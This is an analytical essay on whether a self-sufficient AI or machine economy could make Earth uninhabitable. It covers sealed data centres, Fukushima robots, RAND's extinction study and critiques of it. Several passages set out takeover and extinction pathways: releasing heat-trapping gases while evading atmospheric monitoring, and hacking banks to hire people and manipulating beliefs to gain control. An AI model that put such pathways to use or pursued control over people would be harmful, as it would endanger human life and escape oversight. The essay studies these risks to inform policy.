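Collier asked both debaters what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra named better robot hands, the number of humanoids made, progress in general-purpose robotics and the spread of automation through the AI supply chain. Lee chose the number of humanoids, their abilities and especially their cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they weren't amazing, would suggest he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would keep an essential role.

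Recent growth in humanoid robot shipments favours Cotra's side of the debate. Makers shipped about as many humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 as Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole of 2025, and this year's total is on course to more than triple last year's. By Lee's own test, this should shorten his forecast. The robots' uses have changed less, since only about 18% of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and logistics. There is also little public evidence on repair. The high success rates reported for two companies' robots in November and December measure how well they do their tasks, but a robot that does its tasks accurately can still wear out its elbow in a month.

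AI research has changed most, and Cotra's early dates depend on it. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by February 2026 her January forecasts for AI's software skills already felt much too conservative. In May, METR (2026), where Cotra works, criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

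By August, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

Earlier evidence had been mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes a 2025 METR trial in which AI slowed experienced software developers down, and a later trial that suggested AI sped developers up but had flaws in its method. Cotra wants companies to run such trials on their own staff.

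To do research without people, AIs would also have to complete many tasks in sequence. If a project required ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success and no retries, it would succeed about one time in a thousand. Agents that noticed their failures and tried again would do much better, so research adequacy depends as much on catching mistakes as on avoiding them.

In September OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. A slowdown would delay Cotra's milestones for reasons unrelated to robots.

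None of this research evidence contradicts Lee, who had already allowed that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. The faster research would count against him if it produced robots that learned physical work quickly. So far, Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes and the slow training in Liuzhou suggest that physical skills take a lot of practice.

Cotra most wanted a map of the whole AI supply chain that showed what people and machines do at each step, and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. Epoch AI has done something similar for research, scoring more than 60 tasks from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates each one. Scoring the tasks in mines, chip factories and power plants the same way would be more useful for judging self-sufficiency.

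## Sealed data centres and other places where machines work and people cannot

Once machines no longer need people to maintain them, the Earth can become as hostile as the machines can tolerate. Companies already run computers and robots in places where an unprotected person would die within minutes, which gives some evidence of where that limit lies.

### Project Natick

In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel cylinder full of servers onto the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, about 36 metres down. The experiment, Project Natick, grew out of a 2013 paper by an employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. A smaller vessel had spent 105 days off the Pacific coast of the United States in 2015. According to Microsoft, the Orkney vessel was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, held 864 standard servers in 12 racks and drew 240 kilowatts. Microsoft planned to run it for up to five years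 without maintenance.

The engineers filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. A person breathing pure nitrogen passes out in well under a minute and soon dies. After a crew raised the cylinder in July 2020, Microsoft reported that the servers inside had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

*Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, an article in the trade publication DCD, reports that six of 855 servers broke in 25 months on the seabed, against eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre. (Microsoft says the vessel held 864 servers.) The failure rates were 0.7% and 5.9%, so the servers on land failed 8.4 times as often. With only 14 failures in all, that ratio is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 to 29), but chance alone would produce so uneven a split less than once in a thousand trials.

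The reason the sealed servers lasted longer is less clear. Microsoft's researchers suspected mainly that nitrogen corrodes components less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump them. DCD adds that the temperature outside the vessel was steady. The experiment changed all these conditions at once, so the counts don't show how much each one helped. One of the researchers, Spencer Fowers, said in 2020 that the team still had to "figure out what exactly gives us this benefit".

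Both suspected causes would favour machines in a world without people. If nitrogen helped, computers would last longer in air that suffocates people. If the absence of technicians helped, then technicians cause some of the faults they repair on land, and a data centre without people would need somewhat less repair than present failure rates suggest.

The undersea losses come to about 0.33% a year. At that rate, about 14 servers would have failed over the planned five years. Microsoft intended to take failed servers offline and replace the whole set at the end. The earlier estimate for salvaged chips assumed losses of 5% a year, which leaves under 5% of them after 60 years. At 0.33% a year, 82% would be left, but that figure is far too optimistic because Natick's servers were new and Microsoft expected computers of this kind to last about five years. Even at ten times Natick's rate, 13% would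 remain after 60 years.

AI hardware would be a harder test. The vessel's 240 kilowatts would run at most about 340 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which give off much more heat in a small space than ordinary servers do. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* also warns that failures in a sealed capsule could compound over the years, while technicians on land can complete a full repair within hours. If sealing AI chips cut the 2–5% monthly failure rate reported for IBM's clusters to an eighth, and every failure were permanent, the capsule would lose 14–31% of its chips in five years. A company might find that too expensive, but an AI with no technicians to send could tolerate the loss.

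Natick's servers still relied on people outside the vessel. Their electricity came by cable from the Orkney grid. Lowering and raising the cylinder each took a full day and required unusually calm seas, a barge, winches, underwater robots and marine specialists. After it was raised, a contractor unbolted the end of the vessel and slid out the racks. The experiment shows that computers can run for two years without hands-on care, but it does not show that machines could install or replace them without people.

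Microsoft hasn't built another. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data-centre operations, told DCD that the project had worked but that the company was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Asked about data centres run by robots, she said Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because new servers were becoming so heavy, and that it was "very cognizant that we need people".

### Undersea data centres in China

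The Chinese company HiCloud, also known as Hailanyun, runs undersea data centres as a business. It put its first into operation off the island of Hainan in December 2022. According to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*, each cabin lies 35 metres down and holds up to 500 servers, and maintenance may require lifting a whole module to the surface.

HiCloud's general manager, Su Yang, said in June 2025 that the Hainan site had had no server failures and needed no on-site maintenance. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) reports the claim but doesn't give the number of servers running. At Natick's failure rate, one full cabin would have had about four failures in two and a half years. The count could be zero if the cabins were partly empty for much of that time, or if the company doesn't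 count faults that software can work around.

HiCloud's newer site lies about ten kilometres off Shanghai. According to CGTN's *Why is China putting AI data centers under the sea?* (2026), it has 192 racks on four levels about ten metres below the surface and runs at 2.3 megawatts, nearly ten times Natick's power, with 24 megawatts planned. A crane ship lowered the structure at ten centimetres a minute onto piles in the seabed, with 18 centimetres to spare (Zhang, *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, 2026). A control centre on shore oversees the site.

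The Shanghai design is easier for people to reach than Natick was. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reports that the power equipment sits on a platform above the water, which greatly reduces maintenance costs. A reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu describes seeing some 2,000 servers running under the sea, which suggests that people can enter the cabin. HiCloud apparently chose to give repair crews better access when it had to make the technology profitable.

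Its power supply comes closer to independence. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) describes a direct cable from an offshore wind farm that bypasses the grid. The wind farm has a capacity of 200 megawatts, and the present servers need little more than 1% of that. But Caixin Global reports that the site also has backup diesel generators and a connection to the onshore grid. The turbines need maintenance too, and at typical American staffing levels a wind farm of this size has about nine people on site.

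Robots can't yet take over the repairs. *Computing at Sea* (2026) rates the maturity of undersea technologies on a nine-point scale, where 9 means proven in normal use. Sealed nitrogen capsules score 6–7, and maintenance by autonomous underwater robots scores 3–5. Sealing doesn't protect servers from attack, either. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* cites a 2024 study that found certain sounds from underwater loudspeakers could destroy an undersea data centre.

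### Robots inside the Fukushima reactors

Unlike servers on the seabed, the robots sent into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan have had to move around. Three reactors there melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The robots have had to climb stairs, crawl through pipes and cross wreckage in radiation that would kill a person, and several never came out.

In October 2011 a tracked robot called Quince lost contact on the third floor of the Unit 2 building at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after trouble with its communication cable. In April 2015 a snake-like robot got stuck about ten metres into the vessel around the Unit 1 reactor, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, abandoned it. In February 2017 TEPCO pulled a cleaning robot out of Unit 2 after about two hours because its camera picture was going dark. A week later, debris jammed a track on a robot called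 Scorpion before it reached its target, and TEPCO left it there.

Radiation probably made the camera fail, but the engineers lost the other three robots to cables and obstacles. They did better with a machine designed for one particular space. In July 2017 a small swimming robot explored the flooded vessel in Unit 3 and photographed what appeared to be melted fuel.

People prepared and controlled all of this work. Teams rehearsed on models, and operators in a separate room steered the machines. In August 2024 TEPCO tried to collect a first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2 with a telescopic device like a fishing rod. Workers in protective suits had to push it in with a series of pipes, and TEPCO stopped the attempt after finding the pipes in the wrong order. In September the device's cameras failed, and workers had to replace them. In November TEPCO retrieved about 0.7 grams of the estimated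 880 tonnes in the three reactors.

A human-level AI could have done the planning and steering from outside, as the human operators did, keeping its own processors away from the radiation. But its robots would have had the same snagged cables and jammed tracks, and it would have needed a workshop to build a better robot after each failure.

#### How much radiation machines can take

The gray measures how much energy radiation leaves in a kilogram of material. For gamma rays, one gray is equivalent to one sievert, the unit used for harm to people. Without treatment, about half the people who receive 4–5 gray over a short time die. Ordinary electronics usually fail at doses between a few tens of gray and 1,000 gray. The robots that TEPCO sent into Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi in 2017 were built to survive about 1,000 gray.

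TEPCO first estimated that radiation inside Unit 2 reached 650 sieverts an hour, and later corrected this to about 80. At 80, a person would receive a potentially fatal dose in three to four minutes. Electronics that fail at 200 gray would last two and a half hours, and a robot built to withstand 1,000 would last twelve and a half. Machines this close to melted fuel would therefore last perhaps 50 or 200 times as long as a person, but still only hours.

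Machines' greater tolerance of radiation would matter more at lower dose rates. Suppose that fallout kept the radiation across a region at a thousandth of a sievert an hour. Anyone living there unsheltered would receive nearly nine sieverts a year, which would probably kill them within a few years. Electronics that fail at 100 gray would last more than eleven years, longer than many companies keep their chips. A loss of power could lead to fires at unattended fuel pools, which might create areas like this.

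### What people, microbes and machines can withstand

The nitrogen inside Natick's vessel off Orkney would have killed a person, but when the vessel came up, it had a thin coat of algae and barnacles on the outside, and sea anemones as big as melons had grown in its base. A place where people can't work may suit other living things very well, and the hardiest microbes can tolerate more than most machines.

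| Condition | People | Hardiest microbes | Servers and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | About 35 °C in saturated air kills within hours | One species grows at 122 °C | Most servers need intake air below 35–45 °C, and their chips run at up to about 100 °C |
| Oxygen | Air with less than about 6% oxygen kills within minutes | Many species need none | Electronics need none, but engines and furnaces that burn fuel do |
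| Moisture | Any humidity is bearable in mild weather, but people die within days without water | Growth stops below about 60% humidity, though dry spores can survive for decades | Servers usually need 8–80% humidity without condensation, and sealed machines work under water |
| Radiation | 4–5 gray kills about half | *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives about 5,000 gray | Ordinary electronics fail at tens to hundreds of gray, specially built robots at about 1,000 |
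| Dust | Fine dust damages the lungs, and thick ash can suffocate | Little effect | Dust blocks cooling, jams joints and covers solar panels |

Machines have a clear advantage over people when there is no oxygen or drinking water, and a large one under radiation. They have little advantage in heat, because an ordinary server fails in air not much hotter than people can bear. Dust could be worse for machines than for people. NASA's rover Opportunity worked on Mars for more than 14 years in thin air with almost no oxygen. Nobody touched it in that time, although people on Earth planned its drives. In June 2018 a dust storm blocked the sunlight to its solar panels, and NASA never heard from it again.

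The table also suggests that killing all life is far harder than killing people. Heat or radiation strong enough to kill the hardiest microbes would destroy ordinary servers and robots first. Dryness is the one exception, because every known organism needs water to grow and computers don't, but drying the Earth completely would mean removing the oceans. Sterilising the surface would still leave life underground. Researchers found bacteria living without sunlight or oxygen 2.8 kilometres down in a South African gold mine.

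Engineers can build electronics that survive more radiation and heat than microbes can. Physicists have made chips for particle detectors that survive millions of gray, and NASA has run simple silicon carbide circuits for 60 days at about 460 °C in simulated Venus surface conditions. But NASA's circuits had fewer than a thousand transistors, while an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. An AI running hardware like today's on a sterilised Earth would have to keep it in cooled and shielded buildings.

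People can use shelters too. A submarine crew makes oxygen by splitting water with electricity. One person needs about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, which takes roughly five kilowatt-hours to produce. The 240 kilowatts that the Natick data centre used would make enough oxygen for about a thousand people. Growing their food under lamps would take far more power, but survivors with a reactor or a dam could last a long time in a shelter after the air outside had killed everyone else.

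### Could machines remove the oxygen from the air?

Oxygen keeps people alive and corrodes metal, so contributors to forums on AI risk have long imagined machines removing it. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen.

In one version of the idea, an AI lifts all the oxygen in the atmosphere out of the Earth's gravity. Each kilogram would need at least 6.3 × 10⁷ joules to escape, for a total of at least 7.5 × 10²⁵ joules. This is about 13% of the energy needed to warm the oceans by a hundred degrees, and around 125,000 years of current human energy use.

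Fire seems an easier way to use oxygen up, but there is too little to burn. All living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms, so 12 kilograms of carbon use 32 kilograms of oxygen:

5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 32/12 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ kg.

Burning every forest, animal and microbe would use up roughly 0.1% of the oxygen in the air, lowering its share of the atmosphere from 20.95% to about 20.92%. The death of all plants would not suffocate anyone quickly either. Once the dead matter had rotted, only slow processes such as the weathering of rock would use up the remaining oxygen, over millions of years.

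Burning fossil fuels wouldn't change the result much. If machines burned 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon from coal, oil and gas, a generous estimate of what people could ever extract, they would use up about 1.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The extra carbon dioxide would do far more harm by heating the planet.

Rusting iron also takes up oxygen, but iron ore is mostly iron that has already rusted. If machines smelted ore with electricity, they would release its oxygen, and the metal would take the same amount back when it rusted, so the air would have no net loss. If they used coal, the net loss would be only the oxygen that the coal used.

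To go further, machines would have to dig up material that has never been exposed to air. Shale contains far more carbon than all the fossil fuels, but the carbon is thinly spread. At 1% carbon, using up half the atmosphere's oxygen would mean processing about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of rock. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of raw materials a year, and at that rate the work would take some 225,000 years. An economy that extracted a thousand times as much would take 225 years. The iron in fresh volcanic rock can also absorb oxygen, but only about 1% of the rock's weight, so the machines would need nearly three times as much rock.

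Even then, the lack of oxygen might not kill everyone. Tens of thousands of people live in La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town about 5,100 metres above sea level, where each breath holds roughly half as much oxygen as at the coast. The carbon dioxide from the burnt shale would be deadlier. Burning carbon produces one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses, so if the oceans absorbed none of it, carbon dioxide would make up around 10% of the air, enough to kill people by itself.

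Machines would also have little reason to attempt any of this. To protect their chips from corrosion, they could seal them in a vessel filled with nitrogen, as Microsoft did off Orkney. Filling a vessel of that size takes less than 100 kilograms of the gas.

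## RAND's study of an overheated Earth

Heating the planet could kill people much sooner than removing the oxygen from the air. The closest published study of a deliberately hostile environment is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon wrote for RAND in May 2025.

The RAND researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and that a catastrophe with survivors didn't count. They chose this method partly because they doubted that forecasts of extinction, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers.

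A search like this can find a threat, but it can't show that none exists, since the researchers might have missed a method. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out more generally, in *Extinction of the human species*, that extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so there is little data to test a theory against.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, because some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The team couldn't rule out extinction by engineered pathogens, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

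Deliberately heating the Earth came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental". The hypothesis was about AI, and the danger comes from gases that people could also make.

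Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports on a commission of the medical journal The Lancet that assessed 17 threats. The commission judged that two of them, malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine, had "extinction potential" before 2100, though with a low probability. This differs from RAND's view of nuclear war. The commission put climate change among the 15 lesser threats, which fits RAND's view of ordinary warming, and did not list deliberate heating separately.

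### Carbon dioxide and stronger gases

Vermeer doesn't think AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change. People would move to wherever they could still live, if necessary to the poles.

A rough calculation supports him. Carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the heat radiation at the wavelengths where it works best, so each extra tonne adds less warming than the one before. Every doubling of its concentration warms the planet by about 3 °C. Suppose machines burned 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon from coal, oil and gas, and two-thirds of it stayed in the air. The concentration would reach about 1,850 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation, and the warming would be

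3 × log₂(1,850 / 280) ≈ 8 °C.

This would be a disaster for billions of people, but the Earth has been hotter. About 50 million years ago it was perhaps 13 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and relatives of alligators lived in what is now the Canadian Arctic. People could probably have lived there too.

Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. They absorb radiation that would otherwise escape to space, and the air contains so little of them that each added tonne has nearly its full effect. They also stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatonnes would leave people nowhere to live. That is less than the plastic people make in a year, and 300 megatonnes is under 1% of their annual carbon dioxide emissions.

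His article doesn't give the temperature these gases would produce. If the Arctic was once habitable with 13 °C of warming, the gases could leave no refuge only by heating the planet well beyond that, or so fast that crops and forests failed everywhere before people could adapt. The second possibility is serious because farmers would have decades to adjust, while the animals of the ancient Arctic had millions of years. Still, the claim that no refuge would remain is less certain than the claim that these gases are far more dangerous per tonne.

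Vermeer also notes that an AI would have to evade international monitoring. Making 300 megatonnes over ten years would mean producing 30 megatonnes a year, equal to about two-fifths of the world's annual aluminium output by weight. Scientists sample the air around the world for trace gases. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by thousands of tonnes a year, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

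### What the AI would need

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail.

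In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that catastrophe doesn't require an explicit intention to harm people, because failures within organisations or competition to deploy AI could also cause it. But they count the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes, while RAND considered only extinction by three particular methods. It is hard to imagine anyone accidentally releasing hundreds of megatonnes of these gases, but a machine economy might overheat the planet as a by-product of its industry, which is not one of RAND's scenarios.

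RAND's version of the dependence objection is that AI would need to carry on without people. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down", leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors.

Heating is different because the gases would keep trapping heat after the AI had failed. The Sociable gives RAND's separate list of minimum capabilities for this scenario: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. The list doesn't include surviving without human maintainers, and it seems more accurate for this case than Vermeer's general rule. If the gases made the whole planet uninhabitable, people would die even if the AI lost its power supply the day after releasing the gases. The AI would need to act again only if some people survived in cooled shelters.

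One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who debate AI risk, makes a common argument against extinction, concluding from the dependence objection that a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI before it killed everyone. Another argument in the collection holds that a system that destroys its local environment also destroys itself, so it can't spread across the globe. Long-lived gases may be an exception to both arguments, because they spread through the whole atmosphere by themselves and would remain after the AI failed. But in that case the machines would make the Earth hostile to life without maintaining themselves.

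### Whether machines would survive the heat

Vermeer's article doesn't discuss what the heat would do to the AI's own equipment. Suppose the planet warmed by 20 °C and every machine had to work in air that much hotter.

Power stations would lose little of their output. A steam plant can turn at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into electricity, where *T*h is the temperature of the steam and *T*c that of the cooling water, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 550 °C, the limit is 64% if the water is at 20 °C and 62% if it is at 40 °C, so the plant would lose about 4% of its output. Some French reactors already reduce power in heatwaves, but mostly to comply with rules that protect river life, and machines could ignore those rules. Solar panels lose roughly 0.4% of their output per degree, or 8% for the same 20 °C rise.

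Heat would damage transformers more. Their insulation lasts about half as long for every six degrees of extra heat, so at the same load, 20 extra degrees would age it ten times as fast (2^(20/6) ≈ 10). A transformer that would have lasted 40 years would fail after four. The machines could avoid this by putting less load on each transformer, but they would need more of them.

Data centres could tolerate humid heat that kills people. In saturated air at 35 °C, a cooling tower can cool water to about 39 °C, and some of Nvidia's newest AI servers accept cooling water at 45 °C. That leaves a margin of only about six degrees, which much of the tropics would exceed after 20 °C of warming. The machines would have to refrigerate their data centres there or move them towards the poles, as people would.

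Chip factories need far steadier temperatures. A silicon wafer 30 centimetres wide expands by about 780 nanometres per degree, and the layers of a chip must line up to within a few nanometres. The equipment must therefore keep the wafer's temperature steady to within a few thousandths of a degree. Chip factories already do this with refrigeration, which would work on a hotter planet but use more electricity. In theory, moving heat out of a 22 °C room takes work equal to at least 4.4% of that heat when it is 35 °C outside, and 11% when it is 55 °C. Cooling would thus take about two and a half times as much power, but a factory could still run.

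The hardest work would be outdoors. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or nearly four times as much after 20 degrees (1.07²⁰ ≈ 3.9), so the heaviest storms would bring much more rain. Floods would wash out roads and mines, and robots' batteries would age faster. Repairs are already the hardest work for machines to do without people, and the heat would make more of them necessary. A machine economy with robots to spare could probably cope, but one barely keeping up with breakdowns might not.

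People could also refrigerate their shelters. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, so the equipment that cools one H100 chip could cool seven people. An AI trying to cause human extinction might have to find the survivors and cut off their power.

Heat would bring the machines no benefit to offset these drawbacks. An AI that merely didn't care about people would have no reason to produce the gases, which supports RAND's view that this scenario requires an AI that wants extinction.

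### How long the warming would take

The oceans slow the warming because they have to heat up too. If the gases trapped an extra 25 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about seven times the effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far, the Earth would gain about 4 × 10²³ joules a year. Warming the top 100 metres of the ocean by one degree takes about 1.5 × 10²³ joules, so the surface would at first warm by two to three degrees a year.

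The warming would then slow, because a hotter surface radiates more heat to space and currents carry some of the heat into deep water. In climate simulations that quadruple carbon dioxide all at once, about half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade or so, and much of the rest takes centuries. If each extra watt eventually adds 0.8 °C, then 25 watts would warm the planet by 20 °C, and about 10 °C of that would arrive in the first ten years.

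| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Most of the North American grid fails without operators | 1 day |
| AI processors wear out, by AI Impacts' estimate | 5–7 years |
| Half of the warming arrives | 10 years |
| Half of a stock of salvaged chips fails, at 5% a year | 13–14 years |
| Most of the remaining warming arrives | Centuries |
| The gases leave the atmosphere | Hundreds to thousands of years |

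If an AI released the gases, people would go on running power stations and chip factories for years, at least until harvests failed, and the AI could use that time to build robots to replace them. A sudden plague would give it much less time. If the robots weren't ready when the workers died, the AI would have to run on salvaged chips while temperatures were still rising.

Slow warming would also give people time to shut down the AIs they suspected, or to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Such particles soon fall out of the air, so people would have to keep replacing them for as long as the gases lasted, which they might manage unless civilisation was collapsing.

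### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after RAND's report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, responded on LessWrong. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It mainly argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

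The calculation leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender, but counting about 2,300 Dutch soldiers raises the share to only 0.04%. More importantly, the bombers had an invading army ready to occupy the country, whereas an AI would need forces of its own or people willing to act for it. The Observatory suggests that it could hire people with money from hacked banks, or use social media to manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they didn't resist.

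If an AI gained control, most of RAND's requirements would become much easier to meet. It wouldn't have to hide its chemical plants from governments it ruled. It could order people to maintain its hardware until robots could do so, and only then heat the planet. The speed of the warming would hardly matter. RAND's analysis of the obstacles therefore applies mainly to an AI trying to kill everyone while people still govern themselves.

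Readers of the reply asked for a concrete example of how an AI could do it. One argued that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools for causing extinction, and that losing control would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The reader also thought that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods of extinction. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans.

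The reader is right about RAND's scope. Showing that an AI could take over doesn't refute a finding about what nuclear weapons can do. But Vermeer also concluded more broadly that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of everyone. The Observatory's argument weakens that conclusion, because he hadn't considered an AI that already ruled.

The Observatory hasn't shown that an AI could get into that position, and it concedes that its scenario is speculative. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which abilities would let AI escape human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the systems of the time incapable of it. The safety report came out in February, and AI has advanced quickly since. An AI would also have to stay in control for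 as long as its plan took, which could be decades if it had to build a self-sufficient industry first.

Vermeer and the Observatory draw opposite lessons for policy. Vermeer recommends restricting the heat-trapping chemicals, reducing nuclear arsenals, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research, but he opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits. The Observatory considers this approach irresponsible. Restricting the chemicals would make RAND's heating scenario harder to carry out, whether an AI or a person attempted it, but it wouldn't constrain an AI that had already taken over.

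RAND has since given more attention to the loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The researchers ran the exercise four times to study how the government should respond, not whether the agents could have won.

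## The argument that a self-sufficient machine economy would make Earth uninhabitable

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, argue that machines could end life on Earth without intending to, whereas RAND's heating scenario requires an AI that intends to kill people. According to their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, natural selection will act on self-sufficient machines until they have changed the environment to suit themselves and life can no longer survive in it. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is mostly water and carbon compounds for people and mostly silicon and metal for computers.

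Ellen sets out the theory in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*. It rests on four premises:

1. Machines need different conditions from living things.
2. No controller can track all the physical effects of the machines it controls.
3. Effects that help machine parts last or multiply become more common, because the parts that cause them become more common.
4. The conditions that result are lethal to life.

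If all four are true, giving the machines good goals would not protect anyone for long, because selection would eventually override the goals. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

### Selection without intent

Many arguments about AI risk start from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek computing power and other resources because they help it reach the goal. Ellen's argument doesn't depend on such planning. Suppose a river pump comes in two versions, one of which sheds a little copper into the water. The copper kills the algae that clog the intake, so this version lasts longer. The software that orders replacements picks the longer-lasting version, and after some years nearly every pump sheds copper, though no machine planned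 to poison the river.

The theory covers only self-sufficient machines. At present, people decide which machines to build, and a machine that poisoned its makers would lose its supply of spare parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, points out that people have a reason not to ruin the planet because they depend on it. Self-sufficient machines would have no such reason, and the objection that machines depend on people would not apply to them.

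Landry estimates that selection among such machines would destroy ecosystems in less than 500 years. In support, Ellen argues that factories can reproduce hardware in days to months, that software spreads quickly, and that machines can put existing functions to new uses.

Ellen gives no calculation for the 500-year estimate. Suppose one part in a million has a side effect that lets it leave 1% more successors per generation than the others. Such parts will make up half the total after about 1,390 generations (ln 10⁶ / ln 1.01). That is 116 years if a generation lasts a month and nearly 1,400 if it lasts a year. Five hundred years is therefore reasonable for fast-reproducing parts, provided that nothing detects and corrects the side effect.

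### What machines need and what they tolerate

Roman Yen summarises Landry's work for general readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Yen writes that carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C, and silica, the silicon-oxygen compound in sand, between 500 and 3,000 °C. Life also needs oxygen and water, which corrode metal. Yen concludes that life could survive only behind a barrier that the machines would have to maintain without a single failure, because one self-copying machine that got through would be enough to consume everything inside.

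Industry already manages with much smaller barriers. People work in the same buildings as silicon furnaces, and chip factories run at room temperature. Machines need extreme conditions only inside a few vessels. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleading examples, because machines can measure and control them locally, and that innumerable other conditions would escape control. But Ellen doesn't name a condition that machines would need everywhere and that would kill people.

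Machines tolerate radiation, poisons and a lack of oxygen much better than people do, so pollution that kills people may do little harm to machines. This premise is easier to defend than the claim that machines would benefit from a dead planet, and it is enough to make a machine economy dangerous.

It is also hard to explain how selection could produce global changes. A machine that removed oxygen from the whole atmosphere would protect its competitors from rust as much as itself, so selection would not make it more common. The copper pump, by contrast, spreads because the copper protects the pump's own intake. Machines are therefore more likely to ruin the planet through the by-products of things that help them locally than through changes that help all machines at once.

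### Copying errors and control

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into nine steps but does not prove the most disputed one, that a machine system would need more control to keep its original goals than any system can have. The post notes that physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its atoms, because the atoms' movements average out. But they cannot make long-term predictions of the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, because small errors grow exponentially. If the effects of machines on the Earth behave like the three bodies, no model will be accurate enough.

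But a controller can correct changes it didn't predict. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 °C without forecasting when somebody will open a window. Machines could likewise measure oxygen, temperature and known poisons, and act when a reading drifted. Yen answers this objection by arguing that machines would have no reason to bother, because people could offer them nothing in exchange, but that concerns the machines' motives rather than their ability.

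A reader called Linda made a similar criticism of Yen's article. She said it showed only that an AI would not care about people unless somebody built it to, which writers on AI safety already accept. Landry replied that lasting agreement between two kinds of agent depends on a shared metabolism. But people look after old paintings, which have no metabolism.

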